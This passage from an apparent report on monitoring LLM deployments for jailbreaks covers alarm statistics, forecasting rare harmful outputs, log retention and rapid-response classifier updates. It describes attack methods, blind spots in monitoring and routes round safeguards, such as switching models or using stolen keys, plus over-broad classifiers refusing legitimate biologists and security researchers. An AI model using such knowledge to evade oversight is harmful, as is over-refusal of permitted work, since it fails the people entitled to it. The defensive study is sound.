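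The false alarms may overlap even more. Using both detectors raised the false positive rate only from 1% to 1.1%, whereas two independent detectors with rates of 1% each would have given almost 2%. If each detector had a 1% rate on its own, about nine in ten of its false alarms were on prompts that the other also flagged. The second check in the example would then remove only 5,000 of the 50,000 false flags, and precision would stay at about 1%. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and the overlap could be smaller at the stricter threshold in the example.

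Detectors that use different information should make fewer of the same errors. Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier, and the two tended to miss different jailbreaks. But that result doesn't show whether they also raise false alarms on different harmless conversations.

Filtering by subject can also help by raising the base rate of jailbreaks in the remaining traffic. Cunningham and colleagues mention an OpenAI system whose first stage only determines whether a conversation is about biology. If all 500 jailbreaks were in the 1% of conversations about dangerous subjects, a false positive rate of 0.1% would give only 500 false flags. But the false positive rate would probably be higher in this traffic, because it also contains the harmless conversations that most resemble misuse.

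### Alarms on rising counts

A provider can wait to act until several flags involve the same user or exploit. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless. For example, a provider might wait for three flags on one account in a day. Someone who has 20 harmless conversations a day, each with a 0.1% chance of a flag, would reach three about once in 890,000 days. But a virologist who has equally many conversations, each with a 10% chance of a flag, would reach three on about one day in three.

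The same idea works across accounts if the provider clusters flagged conversations by wording or framing and counts the flags in each cluster. If false flags arrive independently and a cluster averages *m* of them a day, the daily count has a standard deviation of √*m*. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when the count is about three standard deviations above the average.

Suppose use of a new exploit starts at one use a day and doubles every two days, reaching 2^(*t*/2) uses a day after *t* days. The detector flags nearly all of these uses, and they all fall in the same cluster. The table divides the 50,000 daily false flags in three ways.

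| What the provider counts | Usual flags a day in each count | Extra uses a day needed for an alarm | Days until the alarm | Uses of the exploit by then | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flags together | 50,000 | 671 | 18.8 | About 1,900 | One every two years |
| 2,500 clusters | 20 | 13 | 7.4 | About 35 | 12 a day |
| 50,000 clusters | 1 | 3 | 3.2 | About 6 | 950 a day |

Narrower clusters give an earlier alarm because a few extra uses stand out against a small background. But each additional cluster is another chance for a false alarm. If the alarm goes off at four uses a day, a cluster that averages one use a day sets it off by chance on 1.9% of days, so 1,000 such clusters produce about 19 false alarms a day. Each alarm covers about four conversations, so the 19 alarms add up to about 76 conversations to read, far fewer than 50,000 separate flags.

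Raising the threshold delays the alarm only slightly when use grows this fast. If the provider waits for six flags in a cluster instead of four, the alarm comes about a day and a half later, and 1,000 clusters produce fewer than one false alarm a day. Fast growth also compensates for a poor detector, as long as the detector catches some of the uses. If it flagged only 10% of them, as the retrained one did with successful AutoDAN prompts, an exploit would need 130 uses a day to produce 13 extra flags, and the alarm in the middle row would come after 14 days instead of 7.4.

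Daily thresholds work less well for an exploit that a private group uses at a steady, low rate. A cumulative-sum test, which comes from industrial quality control, adds up small excesses over many days. If *x*(*t*) is the number of flags on day *t*, the provider updates a running total

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

and raises an alarm when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* lies between the usual count and the count that the provider wants to detect, so the total normally stays near zero. Suppose *k* is 2 and *h* is 5. Counts of 3, 4, 2 and 5 on successive days give totals of 1, 3, 3 and 6, so the alarm comes on the fourth day although no single day reached six.

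If the usual daily count averages one and a group adds two uses a day, this test takes 5.4 days on average to raise an alarm, compared with 12 days for a daily threshold of six. Each rule gives a false alarm in a given cluster about once every five years. Adding one to *h* delays the alarm by about a day and makes false alarms about 3.5 times rarer. A provider can therefore choose an acceptable false alarm rate and calculate the resulting delay.

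These figures assume that harmless flags arrive independently, which they often don't. A news story about a virus can send thousands of people to a chatbot with similar questions, and a popular prompt for fantasy games can spread as fast as an exploit. There would be more false alarms than the table shows, unless the provider bases its thresholds on how much the counts varied in the past.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

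An alarm based on counts can go off only after people have started using the exploit. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures before any appeared, using a small test to estimate what would happen with many more prompts. Their method relies on a model's answers being partly random, so that a prompt it usually refuses may occasionally work. They call a prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability.

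Many harmful requests succeed occasionally, even without a jailbreak. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

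Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

ψ = −log(−log *p*),

which rises with *p* and spreads out the very small values. Let *S*(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. Results from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggest that for high scores

log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*,

where *a* and *b* are constants. The researchers fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. To predict the riskiest of *n* prompts, they extend the line to the point where *S* is 1/*n*.

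In a hypothetical test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and the straight line implies that it falls by another quarter each time the prompts become ten times rarer. It would be 2.25 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and about 1.69 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts should therefore elicit the behavior about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for the riskiest prompt in the test.

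Jones and colleagues tested the method with requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model generated 100,000 prompts for each substance. In forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the predictions for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sample sizes in that experiment. Forecasts that are too low matter for safety because they give false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores were too low 72% of the time.

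They also forecast the chance that at least one of many prompts would work, which can be high even if each prompt rarely works. For instance, 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success give a 63% chance of at least one success.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it from the model's output probabilities takes little compute. Real attackers would accept many other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would work more than half the time.

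When harmful answers are rare, estimating their rate by sampling requires many full answers. Angell and colleagues needed fewer because they drew answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then corrected for how much less likely the original model was to give each one. If half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's rate of harmful answers is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about that size from 500 answers. They also found that harmless-looking rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one version of a prompt may be far off for another.

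The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and they tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why types of prompt missing from the test are a particular problem for these forecasts. If 1 prompt in 100 million belongs to a type that defeats the model, a test with a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in deployment will contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the other types.

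Schwarzer and Niekum found such errors with real prompts from chatbot users that the dataset marked as toxic. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. To reduce the errors, they fine-tune the model so that its riskiest prompts follow the line more closely. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error of the forecasts for one small model to about a third in the median case. They accept that no forecasting method can succeed if a model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones.

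A new exploit is this kind of rare prompt, so a forecast is poor at predicting its discovery. Forecasts are more useful for prompts like those already in the traces. Jones and colleagues suggest using elicitation probabilities in live monitoring, to measure how close a model is to producing a harmful answer and how long a deployment can continue at low risk. A provider could take a user's failed attempts, run each one many times, and check whether later versions work more often. This could show that the user is making progress even when every recorded response is a refusal.

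### Who bears the cost of false alarms

Human review limits how many alarms a provider can investigate. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flagged conversation, the 50,500 daily flags in the opening example require about 4,200 hours of work, or more than 500 people working eight hours each. The ideal second check would reduce this to about ten people. With nine in ten false alarms shared between the detectors, it would still take more than 470. (The five minutes are invented, and an expert might need much longer to judge an answer about a pathogen.)

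When the response to an alarm is automatic, false alarms burden users rather than reviewers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its monitors sent suspicious requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* acknowledges that this could affect legitimate security work and even work unrelated to security. Security researchers make many of the same requests as attackers when they test systems for weaknesses or analyse malware. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity, though OpenAI recognised that this would not suit everyone. The company expected the measure to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gave no figure. For its later cyber models, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that the company may temporarily limit access while it reviews suspicious activity. A security team could therefore lose access to the model while responding to a break-in.

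The average flag rate can be low even when these safeguards often affect specialists. Suppose a system refuses 0.05% of all requests, and biologists send 0.1% of the requests but receive half of the refusals. The system then refuses a quarter of the biologists' requests, while almost nobody else notices it. Only the 0.05% is a measured figure. Cunningham and colleagues report only an average across all users, not a separate rate for scientists.

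A ban does more damage than a single refusal, and the number of successful appeals gives some indication of how often a provider bans accounts wrongly. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) reports 690,000 banned accounts in the first half of 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. The table shows the outcomes of the appeals.

| Period | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
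|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The share of successful appeals more than tripled between the last two periods, perhaps because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more generously or banned different kinds of users. The figures cover every type of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they can't provide a false positive rate for jailbreak detection. They also leave out innocent users who never appealed. Anthropic still reversed 42,000 bans in six months, about 230 a day, and each of those users had to wait for the correction.

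## What the provider cannot see

A provider may find no jailbreaks in its traces because nobody used one, because somebody did and no detector flagged it, or because somebody did where the provider kept no record. A better detector helps in the second case but not in the third.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) summarises a failure on Anthropic's own platforms, after which the company had to work out which explanation applied. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who gave feedback on Claude for outside vendors used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the log of what they would have flagged. The log would therefore have been empty for all of the roughly 133 million exchanges even if some of these people had been working on a weapon.

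Anthropic still had transcripts, so it used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review them. Excluding testers' work, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This makes misuse less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the review covered all the exchanges, it flagged only about one transcript in every two million, and a filter that strict would probably miss some real misuse. Anthropic also relied on its estimate that a weapons project needs weeks of help. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company changed its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its earlier report had not considered these platforms.

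### Why fewer flags can mean more jailbreaks

Classifiers flag failed attempts more often than successful ones, because an exploit that fully succeeds may not trigger them at all. A fall in flags can therefore mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a better exploit. The table compares the two for a classifier that flags 90% of failed attempts and 10% of successful ones. (All the numbers are invented.)

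| | Attempts a week | Successes | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1,000 | 10 | 892 |
| More than half of the attackers give up | 470 | 5 | 419 |
| An exploit spreads that works 60% of the time | 1,000 | 600 | 420 |

Flags fall by 53% in both cases, but there are 5 successes in one and 600 in the other. With the better exploit, flags would probably fall further, because people who get an answer stop retrying.

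Studies of known attackers omit those the provider never detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then used the results to update its classifiers and probes. Its automated safeguards and investigators had found all 832, so the study includes nobody who evaded both. The updates may help Anthropic find similar accounts without helping it find the ones it missed.

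To find out why flags have fallen, a provider can look at the users who used to trigger them. If they still ask about the same subject and now get answers, somebody has probably found an exploit. The provider can also check a random sample of conversations that no detector flagged. If a share *b* of all unflagged conversations contain jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *b*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*b*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations without finding a jailbreak. At five minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours. If all the jailbreaks were in the 1% of traffic about dangerous subjects, 3,000 conversations and 250 hours would be enough, but this sample would miss any exploit that disguises its subject.

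A cheaper method is to have staff send known jailbreaks through the live system and count how many it flags. Running this test daily on the vendors' platforms would have revealed the missing classifiers almost immediately. But the test can't measure how well the system detects exploits the staff don't know about.

### Where records are missing

Some business customers have a contract for zero data retention, under which the provider discards the text of each request after processing it. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, answers and classifier outputs from its developer service for up to 30 days to look for abuse. For customers with zero retention, it leaves the text out of these logs. Automated systems still check each exchange, and OpenAI still knows which account sent it. But if those systems miss a jailbreak, nobody can check the text again later with a better detector. OpenAI can withdraw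 zero retention from a customer for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk, but it must give written notice first, which would warn the customer if they were the attacker.

Other businesses use a model through a cloud company. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, stored text from Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud stays in the customer's environment on that cloud, where it is presumably harder to compare with the rest of Anthropic's traffic. Unofficial resellers can hide who is using the model. In the virus research case, Anthropic had the text but at first could not tell who was behind it.

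Open-weight models leave the biggest gap in what providers can see. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy, and the developer receives no trace of its use. Evidence may remain on the user's machine. Cisco Talos, a threat research group, has recovered prompt logs that programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave on the computers where they run. In one case, when a model refused, the user switched to an uncensored version, which completed the task. If a company was hosting the first model, its records would end with the refusal, and it could not tell from them whether the user had switched models or abandoned the project.

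These logs can also show that refusals are a misleading signal. One man got a model to build a tool for flooding computer systems with traffic. The model began to resist his requests only after it had delivered the basic tool, by which time he seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android TVs. A provider that waited for a run of refusals would have noticed him too late. But attackers who leave logs behind are probably more careless than average, and the logs may be incomplete. Talos found the instructions that a French-speaking thief of login credentials had written for the model, along with his tools and their output, but no conversation. If an intruder runs such a program on a victim's computer, the log may remain there, but investigators will usually find it only after the break-in.

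If someone steals an account or an API key (a code that lets software use the model at a customer's expense), the provider's records attribute the thief's requests to the customer. Each request may look like ordinary work, so the provider has to look for changes in the account's behaviour, such as new subjects or unusual hours. The customer can then check whether its own staff sent the requests. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic caught several such attacks only by looking across many requests. It learned of another theft from an outside tip in April 2026. Contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to the model without the biology classifiers that block requests. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it,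 but the access path had been open for several weeks.

### The dispute over retention

A provider can close the gap left by zero retention by changing its terms, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It required all prompts and answers on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be kept for 30 days, on every platform. This made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements businesses had already negotiated, with no way to opt out.

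Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when people send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* adds that retention lets the company "research and mitigate jailbreaks", though it does real harm to its relationships with customers. An August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), called retention essential but acknowledged that it endangered the business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

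The tests by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues are independent evidence that a user's history helps a monitor. This supports keeping some record, though not necessarily for 30 days or on Anthropic's servers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that Anthropic argued for storing data for a meaningful period but never for 30 days specifically.

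The main objection is that businesses often have no right to share much of what they send to a model. A law firm's prompts may contain its clients' privileged documents, and a drug company's may contain safety reports about patients. Laws and contracts limit who can see this material, so storing a copy at another company may violate them even if nobody opens it. Firms would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive data. According to Help Net Security, many in regulated industries understood the security argument but still could not use the models.

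A stored copy also creates new risks, because thieves can steal it and courts can demand it. Anthropic allows only a small group of approved reviewers to open flagged conversations, using tools that prevent copying, and records each access in a log that they can't alter. But the stolen API key shows that a company's controls can fail, even though the contractors gained no access to customer data. Nearly all the customers affected are innocent. At the 1% precision of the earlier example, reviewers would read about a hundred innocent users' conversations for each real jailbreak. An attacker, however, could avoid the rule by using another company's model.

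These objections are convincing against a rule that lets a provider keep confidential text and have its staff read it. They are weaker against automated checks, which customers with zero data retention had already accepted for single requests.

### What the compromises lose

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which software looks for patterns across stored requests that OpenAI's staff can't read. In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, an early version was due in late November. Software run by the cloud company scans the stored text for 15 minutes at a time, and the customer decides how to respond to an alert.

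| Arrangement | Where the text is | What the provider's staff receive after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Zero retention | Discarded after processing | A limited signal, without the text |
| Anthropic's June rule | With Anthropic or in the customer's cloud environment, for 30 days | The flagged conversations |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud storage, for 30 days | An alert, without the text |
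| Private Safety Processing | In the customer's storage, or in OpenAI's under the customer's encryption keys | The category and severity, without the text |

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero retention until its new system was ready, so for up to three months it lacked records it had called essential. It may have decided that its other safeguards were sufficient for these customers, or it may have given in to commercial pressure. Some critics still object to the new system. *Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that moving a mandatory copy doesn't remove it. But a bank that keeps the copy in its own storage no longer has to trust another company with it.

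The new systems may detect misuse well, but they make it harder for providers to learn from it. An alert that reads "cyber, severe" gives a provider reason to suspend an account, but it doesn't include the exploit, so the provider can't test the exploit on other requests or add it to a classifier's training data. Customers can choose to share the text, and one whose key was stolen has good reason to. A malicious customer won't share it, and he learns from the alert that the provider has noticed him.

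Comparing activity across customers may also be harder. Software that scans one company's storage can find forty attempts by one employee, but to detect the same exploit at five companies, it would have to send something derived from their text, such as embeddings, to a shared location. Aggregation that hides small groups, as Clio's normally does, would also hide a new exploit.

Limiting access to approved reviewers reduces detection the least, because software can still examine everything, although the specialist who could judge an answer may not be one of those reviewers. A short retention period hinders the investigation of slow attacks more. Someone who spreads 60 requests evenly over 90 days never has more than about 20 of them in a 30-day log. The period also limits how far back a provider can look after discovering a failure. If Anthropic had deleted the vendors' transcripts after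 30 days, it would have had only about 12 million of the 133 million exchanges to review, assuming steady use.

### Displacement between providers

An attacker who gets only refusals from one model can try another provider's model. If that works, the first provider has records of only the failed attempts, and the successful one is in the second provider's traces. FAR.AI's tests from July 2026 suggest that switching models can save the attacker a lot of work. FAR.AI's *Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail once* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak above $14,200 for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

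An automated random search without human guidance found 63 of the 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 of the 249 for Gemini, so finding one didn't always require skill. A universal jailbreak of Grok for cyberattacks alone cost only $24, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

These costs assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools, so they measure how hard the search is rather than what a jailbreak would sell for. FAR.AI also left out more complex attacks and did not test whether the answers would be useful to an attacker. The $14,200 is a lower limit for one kind of search. The later jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol that AI Frontiers reported shows that other methods can succeed.

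There is little direct evidence of attackers switching models. Examples include the user in Talos's logs who moved to an uncensored version and the bird flu researcher who kept to Anthropic's weakest models to avoid the classifiers. Switching helps only if the other model is capable enough. If Grok can provide the same dangerous help for $58, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that unlocks it isn't catastrophic by the definition used here, because the attacker could easily have got that help elsewhere. The danger to the public is no smaller, but Anthropic's traces are the wrong place to look for it. The two companies would have to share information to connect an attacker's failures on Fable 5 with a success on Grok.

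### What quiet traces prove

Suppose a provider believes there is a probability *p* that someone is using a catastrophic jailbreak on its model, and then finds no sign of one. Let *c* be the chance that such a person leaves a usable record, and *d* the chance that the provider detects him if he does. The probability that he exists falls to

*p*(1 − *cd*) / (1 − *pcd*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20%, *c* is 70% and *d* is 50%. Finding nothing then lowers the probability to 14%. With a perfect detector, it would still be 7%, because the provider has no usable record of 30% of such attackers. The provider also can't assume that *c* equals the share of traffic it records. Even if it keeps 90% of all conversations, *c* will be low if most attackers choose the other 10%.

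Anthropic's September report (2026) found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos up to August. Fable 5 had been available for only about nine weeks by then, not counting its suspension in June. The 30-day rule was in force throughout those weeks, so Anthropic had unusually complete records. The finding is some evidence against a long, noisy campaign on Fable 5, but much weaker evidence against misuse by someone who needed only a single answer. All the attackers in the report's cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, but this would also be true if attackers had moved to models that were easier to misuse.

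## Blocking a new jailbreak after a few examples

When a provider finds a working jailbreak in its traces, it can ban the account, but everyone else who has the exploit can still use it. Blocking the exact prompt doesn't help much either, because people can reword it. The provider has to block a whole class of similar prompts, often with only one or two examples to learn from. Rapid response does this in five steps:

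1. Confirm the example. A reviewer or a capable model checks that the prompt really got a harmful answer. Examples can come from the traces or from outside. Anthropic searches with offline classifiers and also pays bounty hunters to report jailbreaks.
2. Generate variants. A language model works out how the exploit functions and writes many new prompts that apply it to other harmful requests.
3. Retrain the classifier on the example, the variants and a similar number of harmless prompts.
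4. Check the refusal rate. The provider runs the new classifier on harmless prompts and adjusts the threshold if it blocks too many.
5. Deploy the new classifier, and keep the old one in case something goes wrong.

The provider needs variants because a single example combines one exploit with one payload, and a classifier trained on it alone may learn to recognise the payload rather than the exploit. If the provider finds the prompt from only one of the five accounts in the invented example, it can train the classifier on variants that put the same wording around other requests. The classifier then learns to recognise the wording that all five prompts share.

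### The original benchmark

Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response in November 2024, after attackers had publicly broken several leading defences within hours of their release. To test the idea, they built RapidResponseBench, which contains six attack strategies, including refining a request until it works, hiding it inside another task, encoding it, and leading up to it over several turns. The targets were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with the classifier Llama Guard 2 screening their prompts. The researchers also altered each strategy, for instance by changing the encoding, to imitate an attacker who adapts after a fix.

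They compared five defences, all of which learned from the same examples and generated variants.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Llama Guard 2 trains on them together with harmless prompts | Best on both the original and the altered strategies |
| Text patterns | A language model writes search patterns that match the jailbreaks | Strong on the original strategies, much weaker on the altered ones |
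| Embedding classifier | A simple classifier learns which embeddings belong to jailbreaks | Also much weaker on the altered strategies |
| Similar examples | Llama Guard 2 reads the five most similar jailbreaks before it judges a prompt | Held up better on the altered strategies |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a reminder of the target's principles to put after the user's prompt | Sometimes better on the altered strategies, but gained little from more variants |

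With one example per strategy, the retrained classifier cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on the original strategies and more than 15-fold on the altered ones. For example, an attack that used to work 24% of the time would work at most 0.1% of the time in its original form and 1.6% in its altered form.

Most of the improvement came from the generated variants. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average across both test sets. With 1,000 attempts to generate a variant of each strategy, the average fell to about 1.3%. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. Going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, but the rate didn't fall steadily as the models got stronger.

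Some of the variants were poor. One encoded request was an almost innocent question about getting secure access to a network. A classifier trained on many such prompts could start to flag harmless questions, so a provider should check the variants first.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. Peng and colleagues had set its threshold to keep the refusal rate constant on the training data. But the harmless prompts for training and testing both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may have done well partly because it adapted to WildChat. A provider could see more false positives if its traffic differs from the classifier's training data.

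### What the benchmark assumes

The researchers gave each defence its examples, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a provider would have found them. This limitation is less serious because the retrained classifier needed only one example per strategy. A detector with a 10% chance of flagging each use of an exploit has a 90% chance of flagging at least one of the first 22 uses. This calculation treats the uses as independent, which is optimistic because an exploit that fools a detector once will often fool it again. The provider also has to recognise the real jailbreak among the false alarms.

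Peng and colleagues designed the altered strategies, which may have been easier to block than what a real attacker would try. Nobody attacked the updated classifier with knowledge of how it worked, and they acknowledge that such attackers may find weaknesses specific to the method. The harmful requests came from a general collection, so the results may not carry over to technical questions about pathogens, where harmless and harmful prompts are much more alike.

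The benchmark is therefore good evidence that one example can be enough to block close variants of a known jailbreak, but much weaker evidence about new jailbreaks designed to get around the fix.

### Other ways to update a safeguard

A provider can also update the model itself. The system in *Test-Time Immunization* (2025) stores each detected jailbreak with a refusal, then trains the model on these pairs. It mixes in ordinary questions and answers so that the model doesn't become too cautious. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that treats unfamiliar prompts as possible jailbreaks and keeps learning from them. After its updates, its median F1 on familiar prompts was 85%, compared with 80% for the best rival. F1 falls when a detector misses attacks or raises false alarms.

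Several newer systems are designed to automate more of the work. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) combines one AI agent that checks prompts with another that checks answers. It updates them using outside sources and its own results, and both kinds of update improved detection.

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu et al., 2026) used a language model to write new detection rules for prompt injections in the web pages and files that an agent reads. Four new rules cut the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from almost 80% to about 39%. In a separate test with nine families of attacks, the system produced no usable rule when given all the missed attacks together, but produced four when given one family at a time. Detection of other attacks from these families then rose from 16% to only 30%. A provider may therefore need to group new jailbreaks by exploit before it can learn much from them.

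### Updates in a live product

The Chinese security company Sangfor has used rapid response in a commercial product since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates a small classifier that screens its customers' chatbot traffic. Staff spend about two hours confirming a new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. AI agents then take about five hours to write 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples and three hours to check them, and retraining takes another six. The whole update, which used to take Sangfor's staff 40 to 90 hours, now takes about 16, or 24 if the classifier needs a second round of training.

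The system deploys a new version automatically only if its F1 on the new threat is at least 95% and its F1 on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than five points. It retrains from the original base model each time, so the company can discard a bad update completely.

Between April and June 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without help beyond the initial confirmation. Ming and colleagues report detection and false positive rates for two of them.

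| Threat | Harmful prompts caught: original classifier | After the update | Harmless prompts flagged: original classifier | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Harmful requests disguised as role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original classifier already caught nearly all the role-play attacks, but it did so by flagging most role-play. Sangfor included harmless role-play prompts in the training data for the update, which taught the classifier to recognise them. A fix can thus reduce false positives if the old classifier was reacting to a style of prompt. These rates come from test sets built around each threat and may be quite different in ordinary traffic. On six general benchmarks, the classifier did about as well after all the updates as before.

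An update for one threat gave little protection against others. For requests disguised as mathematics, F1 rose only from 58% to 69% after five updates for other threats, then reached 97% after the update for that disguise. Piet and colleagues found that jailbreaks mostly change gradually, which helps a provider that blocks each family as it appears. But the first users of a new family will probably still get through.

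The people who built the system reported these results, and none of the threats they describe in detail is catastrophic. The system handles only single exchanges. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data because the models that wrote the samples were weak in that language. An exploit that the generating model can't imitate will defeat this kind of rapid response even if the provider notices it immediately. Anthropic's draft severity scale lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's rating if it relies on a fundamental capability that would take a long time to patch.

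The 16 hours also don't include the time before staff notice the threat. Part of Sangfor's monitoring reports a group of unusual conversations only when it has at least 30 members. In the earlier example of an exploit whose use doubles every two days, the thirtieth use comes after about a week. Finding the exploit sooner would make more difference than saving a day on the update. An exploit that only one attacker uses may never reach 30 uses.

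### The fix for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's response to the Amazon researchers' bypass shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge how quickly a real jailbreak was fixed. Anthropic announced a new classifier on 30 June 2026, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the government order that led to its suspension. The company's account omits the date it received the researchers' report, so the time from report to fix is unknown. Training the classifier may have taken only a small part of the 19 days, since Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon.

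The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic gives no figure for altered versions of the technique, which were harder to block in RapidResponseBench. CAISI, a US government testing centre, tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't publish the test results.

The company acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how many more. When it flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. This disrupts the user less than an outright refusal, unless the task needs the stronger model.

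### The cost in refused requests

With the 50 million daily conversations of the earlier example, a fix that raises the refusal rate by 0.01 percentage points causes 5,000 more refusals a day. If their effects added up, ten such fixes would triple the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. They need not add up, because a provider can retrain on all the known jailbreaks together and include more harmless prompts, as Sangfor does. But a provider in a hurry may accept false positives first and try to remove them later.

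In June 2026, after criticism of Anthropic's safeguards on requests to develop advanced language models, a company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as Anthropic refined these classifiers for new threats.

False positives can take much longer to remove than to introduce. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind the classifier, consulting experts, producing new training data and checking that the new version still caught harmful requests. On 7 August, 59 days after the launch, an update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Even then, professional researchers in fields such as virology still couldn't use Fable 5 for much of their work.

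This restriction was a precaution at launch, not a response to a jailbreak, but an emergency fix could have a similar effect. If a provider blocks a whole subject because it can't yet recognise the exploit, legitimate users in that field may have to wait weeks for a more precise classifier.

### Attackers who learn from a fix

*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an imbalance in which an attacker can revise his prompt after each failure, while a fixed defence retains nothing from those attempts. Rapid response lets the provider learn from attacks too, but each update also gives the attacker a new target to study and test.

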